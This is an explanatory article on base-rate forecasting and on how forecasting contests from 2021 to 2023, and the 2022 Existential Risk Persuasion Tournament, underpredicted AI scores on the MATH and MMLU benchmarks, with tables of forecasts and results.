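# How forecasters who start from base rates underpredicted AI benchmark scores

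## What base-rate forecasting is and how test scores are forecast

Base-rate forecasting is a way of predicting an event by first asking how often, or how fast, similar events have happened in the past, and then considering what is special about this case. Psychologists recommend it as a remedy for overconfident planning, and people with the best records in forecasting contests rely on it. Since 2021, researchers have asked such people questions about artificial intelligence, often what score the best AI system will reach on a given test by a given date. A fixed test like this is called a benchmark, and the best credible score at a given date is called the state of the art. On several prominent benchmarks of 2021 and 2022, especially in mathematics, AI systems soon reached scores that skilled forecasters had considered unlikely. On other questions, the forecasters came close or expected more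 progress than occurred. Whether the large errors reveal a weakness in the method or only a poor use of it depends a good deal on how one defines the base rate of a test score.

### Base rates, the outside view and the inside view

The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, when the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished. Among those that had, he could recall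 none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later.

Fox's 40% and his seven to ten years are base rates, which measure how often or how fast something has happened in comparable past cases. The other curriculum teams are the reference class, the set of cases from which he took those rates. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called a forecast that starts from such a class the outside view, and one that starts from the particulars the inside view. Here the particulars were the team's outline, its pace so far and its confidence. Fox knew both the base rates and the particulars from the start, yet his first guess was within the optimistic consensus. A forecaster who starts from base rates takes the rate for the class as a baseline, the prediction one would make knowing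 only the category, and then adjusts it for the details of the case.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this instance a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. More generally, he argues that the outside view indicates the right ballpark, provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because most cases belong to many classes. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley who set up one of the first contests for predicting AI test scores, gives an example in *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), his lecture notes for a forecasting course. In November 2021 he asked how likely Joe Biden was to be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Excluding the five that ended before the point Biden had reached gives 49 of 53,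 or 92%. Mortality tables for a 78-year-old man give about 85%. These estimates are similar, but a badly chosen class can mislead. Steinhardt cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning in 2016, on the ground that he belonged to a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president", none of whom had ever won. He advises using the simplest class available or averaging over many.

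The same notes cover events that have never happened, where a naive base rate would be zero. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n trials. Under this rule, someone who was late to their first two meetings has a 25% chance of being on time for the third, because a short record of failure is weak evidence that the failures will continue.

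### Why the method earned its standing

Much of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team at the University of Pennsylvania, won. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the victory to training, teamwork, better formulas for combining forecasts, and moving the best performers into elite teams.

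Those elite performers, called superforecasters, were the top 2% of the first year's participants (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). They are generalists with a proven record, whereas researchers choose domain experts for their knowledge of a subject, whether or not they have ever forecast anything. In a passage from the book *Superforecasting*, reprinted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), superforecasters asked whether a certain family owns a pet would begin with the share of American households that own one, about 62%, and only then consider the family's income, children and house.

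*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a four-year experiment that tested the project's training. The project randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to a course that lasted less than an hour, and those who returned the next year stayed in the same group. The course taught people to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes), average independent estimates, update on new evidence in proportion to its worth, and watch for common biases. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

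| Tournament year | Mean Brier score, control group | Mean Brier score, trained group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is a good result for an hour of instruction, and it recurred every year, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from base rates. In the first year, a second group instead took a course on building scenarios and questioning assumptions, and improved by 11%, slightly more than the group that learned about base rates. The direct evidence on comparison classes comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked a box to show which principle each written explanation used. Forecasts with the 580 explanations that cited comparison classes had a mean Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters cited no principle and 0.49 for forecasts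 that the control group explained. The gap is large, but forecasters chose when to cite the principle, and they may have done so mostly on questions with an obvious comparison class, which are probably easier. Chang and colleagues decline to conclude that the other principles played no part.

The tournament questions were about events that would settle within months, in a field where the usual state of affairs often persists. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are strong at forecasting short-run events that anyone can verify. For harder subjects, they propose exercises in telling stable systems, where feedback dampens change, from unstable ones, where feedback amplifies it and can quickly send things out of control. The principles listed for the original training included no such exercise. Much of the later disagreement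 is about whether AI progress between 2021 and 2026 belongs with the stable or the unstable systems.

### A forecast of a test score

In the contest that Steinhardt describes in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), his research group asked forecasters to predict the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Because a score is a number, forecasters answered with a probability distribution instead of a single probability, spreading 100% of their belief over the possible scores.

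The median of such a distribution is the score that the forecaster thinks is equally likely to prove too high or too low. A percentile is the value below which a given share of the forecaster's probability lies. Suppose a forecaster's 5th percentile is 8%, their median is 15% and their 95th percentile is 30%. If the best system then scores 35%, the forecaster gave at most a 5% chance to a score that high. The median was 20 points too low, but the more serious error was that the distribution was too narrow. A forecaster with the same median and a 95th percentile of 50% would have missed by as much, but the result would have fallen within the range they thought likely.

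One result above a forecaster's 95th percentile is weak evidence of a bad forecast, since even an ideal forecaster will see about one result in twenty land there. Judging a forecaster means checking calibration, which is whether events given a 90% chance happen about nine times in ten. This takes many questions, preferably ones whose answers don't all depend on the same event.

Contests pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the best expected score goes to whoever reports their actual belief. The Brier score shows how this works. If a forecaster reports probability p for an event, the penalty is 2(1 − p)² when the event happens and 2p² when it does not. Someone whose real belief is q can then expect a penalty of

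2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)².

The forecaster's report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If the forecaster believes 70%, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.50 for reporting either 50% or 90%, so underconfidence and overconfidence of the same size are penalized equally.

A common rule for grading a forecast distribution over test scores is the logarithm of the probability density it placed on the true result. Suppose two people both expect 20%, one with a bell curve of standard deviation 3 points and the other with 10. If the result is exactly 20%, the narrow forecast scores 1.2 higher. If the result is 40%, it scores 19 lower. A narrow distribution gains a little when the result is close to what the forecaster expected and loses much more when it is far off, so a rational forecaster narrows it only with good reason. Metaculus, a forecasting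 platform, tells participants in its AI tournament that they should expect the highest score if they report their true beliefs. Prizes there depend on rank, however, which gives an entrant who wants a top prize some reason to gamble on an outlying number.

### Three anchors

A forecaster of test scores who wants to start from a base rate has at least three candidates. All come from the past record, and each can be called a base rate.

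One method, the no-change rule, predicts that the state-of-the-art score will stay where it is. Steinhardt's class notes, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, call this a zeroth-order approximation and give an example in which it came close. The United States deported 332,227 people in 2016, and his students had to guess the figure for 2018, which was 337,287.

Another is the past yearly gain in percentage points. If the best score is now s and rose by g points over the last year, extending that trend in a straight line gives s + gT after T years. This allows for progress but assumes a constant pace.

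The remaining anchor is the past gain, measured on a scale that allows for acceleration. For a quantity without a ceiling, the usual choice is the logarithm, on which steady growth means multiplying by the same factor each year. Test scores have a ceiling, so a better choice is the log-odds, the logarithm of s/(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction. A steady yearly gain in log-odds traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Scores near the bottom multiply from year to year, so the gain in points keeps growing. The curve is steepest around the middle and flattens near 100%.

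The choice among the three can matter more than any later adjustment. On a test where the best score has just doubled from 5% to 10%, the three forecasts for three years ahead are 10%, 25% and 51%. Steinhardt uses the early Covid epidemic to make the same point. Confirmed cases in the United Kingdom were flat until 23 February 2020. A straight line through the days around that date predicted a slow climb, whereas a line through the logarithms predicted many more cases and fitted the first half of March much better. But extending the logarithmic line for four months would have had everyone in the world infected. Every fast trend meets some limit, and it is hard to say when, though Steinhardt adds that most people underestimate how long trends last. He offers no rule for deciding between a no-change forecast and a trend forecast when they conflict, and sets the question as an exercise for the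 class.

Some forecasters call all of this the outside view, a loose usage that Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* criticizes. All three anchors are also hard to apply to a new benchmark, which has a current score but no yearly gain, so a forecaster must estimate its rate of progress from older tests. In 2021, the older tests suggested that progress would be fast. Researchers introduced GLUE, a set of language tasks, in 2018, and the top models passed the human level within a year. They caught up with humans on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, still finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The forecaster has to judge whether a given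 new test will do the same.

### The two tests: MMLU and MATH

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. With four options per question, guessing yields 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model tested, scored 43.9%, and a smaller model with extra training in question answering scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 had all scored close to chance, so nearly all the recorded progress had come with the step up to the largest version.

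*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Each problem has one exact final answer and no multiple-choice options, so guessing is almost useless. Six university students each tried 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator and scored between 40% and 90%. Language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

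MATH seemed hard partly because scores were low and partly because making models larger, which was raising scores on most other language tests, hardly helped. The 6.9% came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that the team had trained on extra mathematics. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no such training, got 5.2%. Models scored lower when they wrote out their steps before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the modest gain from size and calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

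The figure of 10³⁵ is itself a trend extrapolation, with model size rather than time on the horizontal axis, and it holds only as long as nobody changes how models learn or how people use them. Hendrycks and colleagues stated that condition, but it was easy to overlook. Steinhardt, one of the paper's co-authors, recalls that at least one person called the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond what machine-learning models could do, and that he had been somewhat worried about this himself.

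## The Hypermind forecasts of the MATH and MMLU tests, 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt's contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by giving accurate probabilities for future events. It opened in August 2021 and took forecasts until the end of September. It had six questions, each with a $5,000 prize pool. Two were about the computing power that different countries and organizations would use. The other four were the benchmark questions, with yearly deadlines from 2022 to 2025. The prizes were larger for later years, rising from a total of $3,000 for the 2022 forecasts to $12,000 for the 2025 forecasts.

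Professional forecasters on platforms like Hypermind work much as superforecasters do. According to Steinhardt, their techniques include using base rates, reference classes and trend extrapolation, weighing expert opinions, and considering possible surprises. However, anyone could enter, so the participants were paid but not selected for skill. Steinhardt put their number at 60 to 70 per benchmark.

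Besides MATH and MMLU, the crowd forecast scores on two other tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize what happens in a short video. An adversarial version of CIFAR-10 measures the share of small pictures that a system still sorts correctly into ten classes after an attacker has altered each one slightly to fool it. It is a test of robustness, whereas the other three test ability.

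### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score on that date | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The video and CIFAR-10 results lay somewhat toward the edges of the crowd's forecasts, where it had still placed some probability. If all four forecasts had been well calibrated and independent, there would have been about a 5% chance of two or more results falling outside their 90% intervals. But MATH and MMLU scores both depend on how good large language models are, so the evidence against the crowd is weaker than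 it would be if the forecasts were independent.

The two large misses differed in that the MATH record moved on a single day, while the MMLU record rose in steps from its initial 48.9%. In December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed, DeepMind's Gopher model reached 60.0% on MMLU, passing the median forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% at the end of March 2022. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on much more text.

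Steinhardt found the overall pattern somewhat worrying because the one measure of robustness had advanced more slowly than people expected, while the measures of ability had advanced faster. One robustness test with an error of under four points is weak evidence for that concern. The CIFAR-10 result is more useful as evidence about the forecasters. Users of the same platform, in the same weeks, made a forecast that was too high, so they did not simply underestimate all progress in AI.

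### Minerva and the day the question resolved

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google published Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science that scored 50.3% on MATH. The record had been about 7% since early 2021. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

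Minerva combined several changes, most of them fairly simple. Google's researchers began with PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it further on technical writing. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, describes the extra training data as 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and of web pages containing mathematical notation. Formulas had often been filtered out of earlier collections of web text. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Minerva, the largest model was trained on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of this text, and the smallest, with 8.6 billion parameters, on 164 billion. The largest model did best even though the researchers considered it highly undertrained.

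The other changes concerned how people use a trained model. With chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few problems worked out step by step, and the model then writes out its own steps before giving an answer. This had added about 40 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Minerva also attempted each problem many times, and the most common final answer counted as its answer. This helps because wrong attempts tend to produce many different answers, while correct attempts usually produce the same one. The largest model scored only about a third on MATH with a single attempt, and this majority vote added almost 17 points.

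Size mattered much less. The 540-billion-parameter version scored about 7 points higher than the 62-billion one, which puts the smaller model, with voting, at about 43%. That model was roughly a third the size of GPT-3, yet it passed 40%, the score for which Hendrycks and colleagues had projected 10³⁵ parameters in 2021. They were right that progress would need more than size, but they could not tell from their extrapolation how soon the other improvements would arrive. Those improvements took about sixteen months.

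By September 2021, researchers had published MATH results for only a couple of setups, neither of which used voting or the new style of prompting. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, argued in reply to Steinhardt's review that having so few results was a reason for a wide distribution, and that even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance. He proposed taking the base rate from what happens to other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That rise closely resembles the one on MATH, but Evans admitted that he was speaking with hindsight, and one example chosen afterwards can't establish a base rate. He suggested that somebody plot the data for many benchmarks.

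If Minerva had been published a day later, the crowd's large miss on MATH would have come in the second year instead of the first. The crowd forecast scores of about 21%, 31% and 52% for June of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early, and by June 2023 the record was 69.6%. The crowd did expect progress to accelerate, with yearly gains of 5.8, 8.3, 10 and 21 points, so it was not applying a no-change rule or drawing a straight line. But the acceleration it forecast was too slow, and it started from a score that one publication made out of date.

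### How far the contest's design explains the miss

Steinhardt suggested that the forecasters might not have tried very hard, or that the platform might have kept them from giving their real views. The pay was low. Averaged over all participants, $5,000 came to about $80 each per benchmark, or $20 for each date. The average was lower for the 2022 questions. If the six questions shared the first year's $3,000 equally, the MATH forecast for June 2022 paid about $500 in total, or less than $10 per participant.

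The platform also limited how wide a distribution a participant could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with strong records on several platforms, criticized these limits when he published his contest forecasts in 2021, before anyone knew the results. He wrote that the limits seemed arbitrary, varied from question to question, and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. Steinhardt accepted that the limits could have made the intervals too narrow.

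The cap on width limited Lifland's MMLU forecast but not his MATH forecast, which was narrower than the cap allowed. In his notes on MMLU he had written, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of a distribution's width). Afterwards he estimated a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the cap, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd. On MATH, he would probably have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves in one forecast, as Metaculus allows. Even so, he was 90% confident that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile, and he called his prediction quite poor.

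Lifland's remark about combining curves matters because a single bell curve is a poor fit for a record that may either stay put or jump. Suppose a forecaster's curve is centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The forecaster then moves a tenth of the probability out of the curve and spreads it evenly between 0% and 100%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, this lowers the score by 0.08 if the result is exactly 12.7% and raises it by 7.1 if the result is 50.3%. Spreading probability this way was hard on Hypermind, but nothing in Lifland's account suggests that he would have done much of it had it been easier.

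For MATH, the better evidence is a forecast made outside Hypermind. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group used software that allowed a distribution of any shape. Minerva's 50.3% lay at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, so the group gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the score would be at least that high in 2026. Minerva had reached it in 2022. A forecast by the group for 2022 would presumably have put that score much further into the tail. Low pay, the cap and lack of skill are unlikely to explain this underprediction. The forecast is not fully independent evidence, however, because Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, and people who forecast together tend to share assumptions.

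The chart that forecasters saw may also have lowered their forecasts. According to a participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt's review of the second round, Hypermind plotted the current score beside the question. The commenter was willing to bet that this pulled the less informed entrants downward, which is plausible, but nobody tested it. If the chart had this effect, it did not stop the CIFAR-10 forecast from being too high, and Samotsvety's forecast was far too low without the chart. Any conscientious forecaster would also have looked up the current MATH score of 6.9% first.

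Lifland later explained his error differently in his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* (2022). He wrote that he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and had given too little weight to the base rate of fast progress on new language benchmarks. By this account, he neglected a relevant base rate rather than trusting base rates too much. However, he had not seen a thorough analysis of that rate and was guessing from cases such as SuperGLUE.

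According to the retrospective, too many results on Lifland's numeric Metaculus questions of all kinds had also landed in the outermost few percent of his distributions. His yes-or-no forecasts did not have this problem at the extremes. So at least one skilled forecaster habitually drew his distributions too narrowly, whatever the subject. Despite his bad misses on both tests, he finished 70th of 146 in Hypermind's 2022 ranking, slightly above average, so most of his competitors must have missed badly as well.

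### Who would have done better

Steinhardt had been surprised by how bold the forecasts were. Most people would score below 50% on MATH and the best model was at 6.9%, yet the crowd predicted 52% by 2025. He wrote that a score above 50% would impress him and 80% would impress him greatly. The crowd's path implied 80% by about 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me". He raised his own expectations of AI progress in response, but not by enough. Lifland thought Steinhardt deferred too much to the crowd, since anyone could enter, and he forecast slower progress than the crowd on every question about the pace of AI. On the 2022 question, the crowd was less wrong than both Steinhardt, who set it, and Lifland, one of the crowd's best-known members.

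Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He had expected less progress than the crowd did, but believed he expected more than most of his colleagues. Some of his students called his views on progress much more aggressive than the norm, and he cited a remark that MATH was a pointless dataset. He acknowledged that this evidence was indirect, because no researchers had registered predictions in advance. His impression of what colleagues believed came mostly from conversation. He invited researchers to record numerical forecasts for the following year and started with his own.

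### The second round, to June 2023

Metaculus opened its version of the MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva appeared. Steinhardt made his forecasts in an hour-long session with his research group, in which they listed considerations, looked up facts, forecast, discussed and forecast again. He published the reasoning as *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). Hypermind took new forecasts until 14 August.

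| Forecast made in July 2022 | MATH, median for June 2023 | MMLU, median for June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | 83% |
| Best score on 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results came from OpenAI's GPT-4. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was unusual under his forecast. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had because its MMLU forecast, though also too low, was closer. Two results are too few to establish calibration, as he noted about his own record.

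Hypermind also did well on MATH. Its distribution was narrower than the others and contained the answer, so Steinhardt gave it the better mark there. On MMLU, the result lay far outside the distribution, as it had the year before. This miss is harder to excuse than the one on MATH in 2022, because the crowd could have done much of the arithmetic from published numbers. Chinchilla held the overall record at 67.5%, but on the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, Minerva scored 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A single model as good as the better of the two in every subject would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%, and building it would take no new ideas. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would do so within the year, and he pointed out publicly in July that Hypermind's 72.5% seemed too low. The contest stayed open for another four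 weeks. By October, a Google model called Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%.

Stale forecasts may be part of the explanation. One participant asked whether Hypermind's 2023 numbers still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated, but nobody answered. The crowd's MATH forecast did rise, from 21% to 64.1%, so most active forecasters must have taken Minerva into account there. Perhaps they did not do the same for MMLU. The same participant considered Hypermind's users less informed than those elsewhere. He had stayed out of the MMLU question himself because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

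Steinhardt used several base rates and checked each against a list of particular causes. For MATH, he started with the recent pace. Scores had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in about fifteen months, or 2.9 points a month, and a straight line at that rate gave 85% for June 2023. He then found that large early gains on older benchmarks had usually given way to slower ones, and guessed that progress on MATH would run at 60% of its former speed. That gave 71%. He also counted publications. Laboratories had released six record-setting language models since the beginning of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If releases arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. A similar calculation for papers on mathematics gave a 33% chance of none. He combined these into a 12% chance of no significant progress on MATH, so his distribution kept some probability near 50%.

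On MATH, the unslowed trend would have overshot by more than 15 points, while the slowed-down trend was within two. On MMLU, he expected progress to run at 75% of its former speed because the test had already passed its stage of huge early gains. Starting from the 74.2% implied by combining two existing models, this gave 85%, while an unslowed trend gave 89%. The result was 86.4%. In this round, it was right to predict somewhat less change than the recent trend implied. However, the slowdown factors of 60% and 75% were guesses, and a guess of 30% would have seemed just as careful on the same evidence but done much worse.

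He made his last adjustments without a model. He raised his forecasts a little because he had underestimated progress before, then again because the Metaculus median was higher than his.

### Where the MATH gains came from

Steinhardt had published the reasons for his forecast, so he could later check whether it was right for the reasons he gave. Before forecasting, he had asked where further improvement on MATH might come from and how many points each source could add. The table compares his expectations with what happened and with his later estimate of each source's contribution.

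| Possible source of gain on MATH | Expected in July 2022 | What happened by June 2023 | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority vote for choosing among answers | 8 points easy to imagine, up to 25 | Added about 10 points, but the rules disqualified the result | 0 |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | Less than Minerva had, 1.5 billion tokens against 26 billion | −1 |
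| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5, up to 10 | Came through training on step-by-step solutions | 8 |
| A better balance between a model's size and its training text | 4, if anyone did it | Probably present in GPT-4 | 4 |
| A larger model | a couple of points, if anyone built one | GPT-4 was probably larger | 5 |
| More general training text | not on the list | Probably present in GPT-4 | 2 |

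Lightman and colleagues set the record by training GPT-4 further on mathematics, mainly to study a new way of checking solutions. Steinhardt credits the largest gain to a part of the training meant to make solutions easy to divide into steps. Lightman and colleagues had the model produce many solutions, kept those with the correct final answer and trained the model on these. They did not intend this to teach the model anything new, but Steinhardt thinks it did, because a similar procedure had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%.

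He presents these estimates as guesses, and the split among GPT-4's advantages is especially rough because OpenAI published little about how it built the model. The estimates add up to 18 points, his rounded figure for a rise of 19.3. Beforehand, he had thought a 14-point rise was easy to imagine and 21 points was the most likely middle value, provided that some large organization tried.

The total was therefore close, though the mix of improvements behind it differed somewhat from his forecast. He had expected the most from better ways of choosing among answers. Lightman and colleagues achieved this, but they trained their checker on data that the contest's rules excluded. If their result had counted, the score would have been about 80%, still below his 80th percentile of 84%. He had not accounted for larger models usually being trained on more text. He had also forgotten that a new system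 can be worse than the old one in some respects, and this one had trained on less mathematics. In the other direction, he had expected only some of his sources of improvement to help, and most did.

For MMLU he listed fewer sources of improvement. He expected gains from general increases in scale, combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, and better prompting, plus about 3 points from further progress in scientific subjects. He gave a 20% chance to a significant contribution from systems that look facts up. GPT-4 set the record after seeing five example questions per subject, with no written-out reasoning and no lookup. Most of the gain came from scale, as he had predicted, and scale probably contributed a little more than he had allowed for. Several known techniques would likely have raised the score further, but the forecast was of published results, and nobody had formally documented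 their effect on MMLU.

For the next round, he advised himself to leave more room for "other" sources, including tricks that companies use without reporting them. Someone taking an outside view would also recommend widening a forecast this way.

### The scores after June 2023

Within two months of the second deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3% on MATH, and people disagreed about whether it counted. One commenter on Steinhardt's review noted that the people tested on MATH had no calculators, and that a short program can solve some competition problems by trying every possibility. Another found nothing in the wording of Steinhardt's question that ruled out such tools. Counting the result would have changed the MATH score by about 15 points, more than any of the forecast errors in the second round.

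*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) had already asked Metaculus forecasters a stricter version of the question. It asked for the best result by 1 January 2025, and an early comment excluded calculators. The question resolved at 94.8%. The Hypermind crowd had originally forecast 52% for June 2025. Metaculus forecasters, who made their predictions after Minerva, had given a median of 88% for the same date, so even the best-performing group of 2022 was 6.8 points too low with half a year left. A score of 80% by 2028 had seemed wild to Steinhardt, but models reached it at least three years early.

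He also changed his opinion of the experts. In 2022 he had thought that researchers would do worse than the Hypermind crowd. A year later he ranked the AI experts of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament just behind Metaculus and himself, and ahead of Hypermind and the tournament's superforecasters. He noted that experts who volunteer for a forecasting exercise may be better informed than the rest. But he suspected that effort explained part of the difference, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the tournament had asked for numerical forecasts and offered some money for accurate ones.

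## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: AI tests and the mathematics olympiad

The AI experts whom Steinhardt ranked above the Hypermind crowd were taking part in a tournament about global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it in 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views on pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI could persuade one another. It also asked for near-term forecasts of AI test scores. Superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions and, unlike Hypermind's entrants, read each other's arguments and had months to revise their forecasts.

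### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote jointly with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The later count must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about an AI catastrophe. Thirty AI specialists also answered it. The remaining experts worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general.

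Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for more debate, after which everyone forecast individually again. In the last stage, participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that draws on the forecasts, says participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Low effort is therefore a much less plausible explanation for their errors than it was for Hypermind's poorly paid entrants.

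The prizes rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for dates after 2030 could not be checked for years, so FRI used what it calls reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn more by correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. A companion article by Hadshar on AI risk reports that superforecasters did better at this than experts, and that their lead came from predicting one another. This may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The scores for 2024 did not depend on reciprocal scoring, but this closeness means that 89 superforecasters probably provide far fewer than 89 independent opinions.

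Forecasters in the tournament predicted the best scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024 and in 2030. They also predicted the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

### The probabilities given to what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, published in September 2025, reports the results for four AI outcomes: scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, and a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. QuALITY is a reading test with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The questions are written so that people who only skim the passage will often get them wrong. The test measures whether a model can use a whole document, while most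 earlier reading tests needed only a paragraph.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

FRI describes these as the probabilities that each group assigned to the achieved outcomes. For a test score, this probably means the probability of a score at least that high, since the chance of any one exact score would be tiny. If so, the superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH puts the result at about their 91st percentile.

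If forecasts are well calibrated, results fall at every percentile equally often, so these numbers should average 50% over many questions. The experts' 24.6% is about half of that and the superforecasters' 9.7% about a fifth. FRI lists QuALITY among the tests where scores were much higher than participants anticipated, but the experts gave that result 43.5%, which puts it close to their median.

The averages are stronger evidence against the forecasters if the four outcomes were independent. In that case, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the odds would be roughly one in ten and one in four. The actual correlation was somewhere in between, and probably nearer the second case, because progress in language models drove all four. The 38 resolved questions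 also included other measures of AI progress, and FRI grouped these four under a heading about underestimated progress, so the average over every AI question could well be higher.

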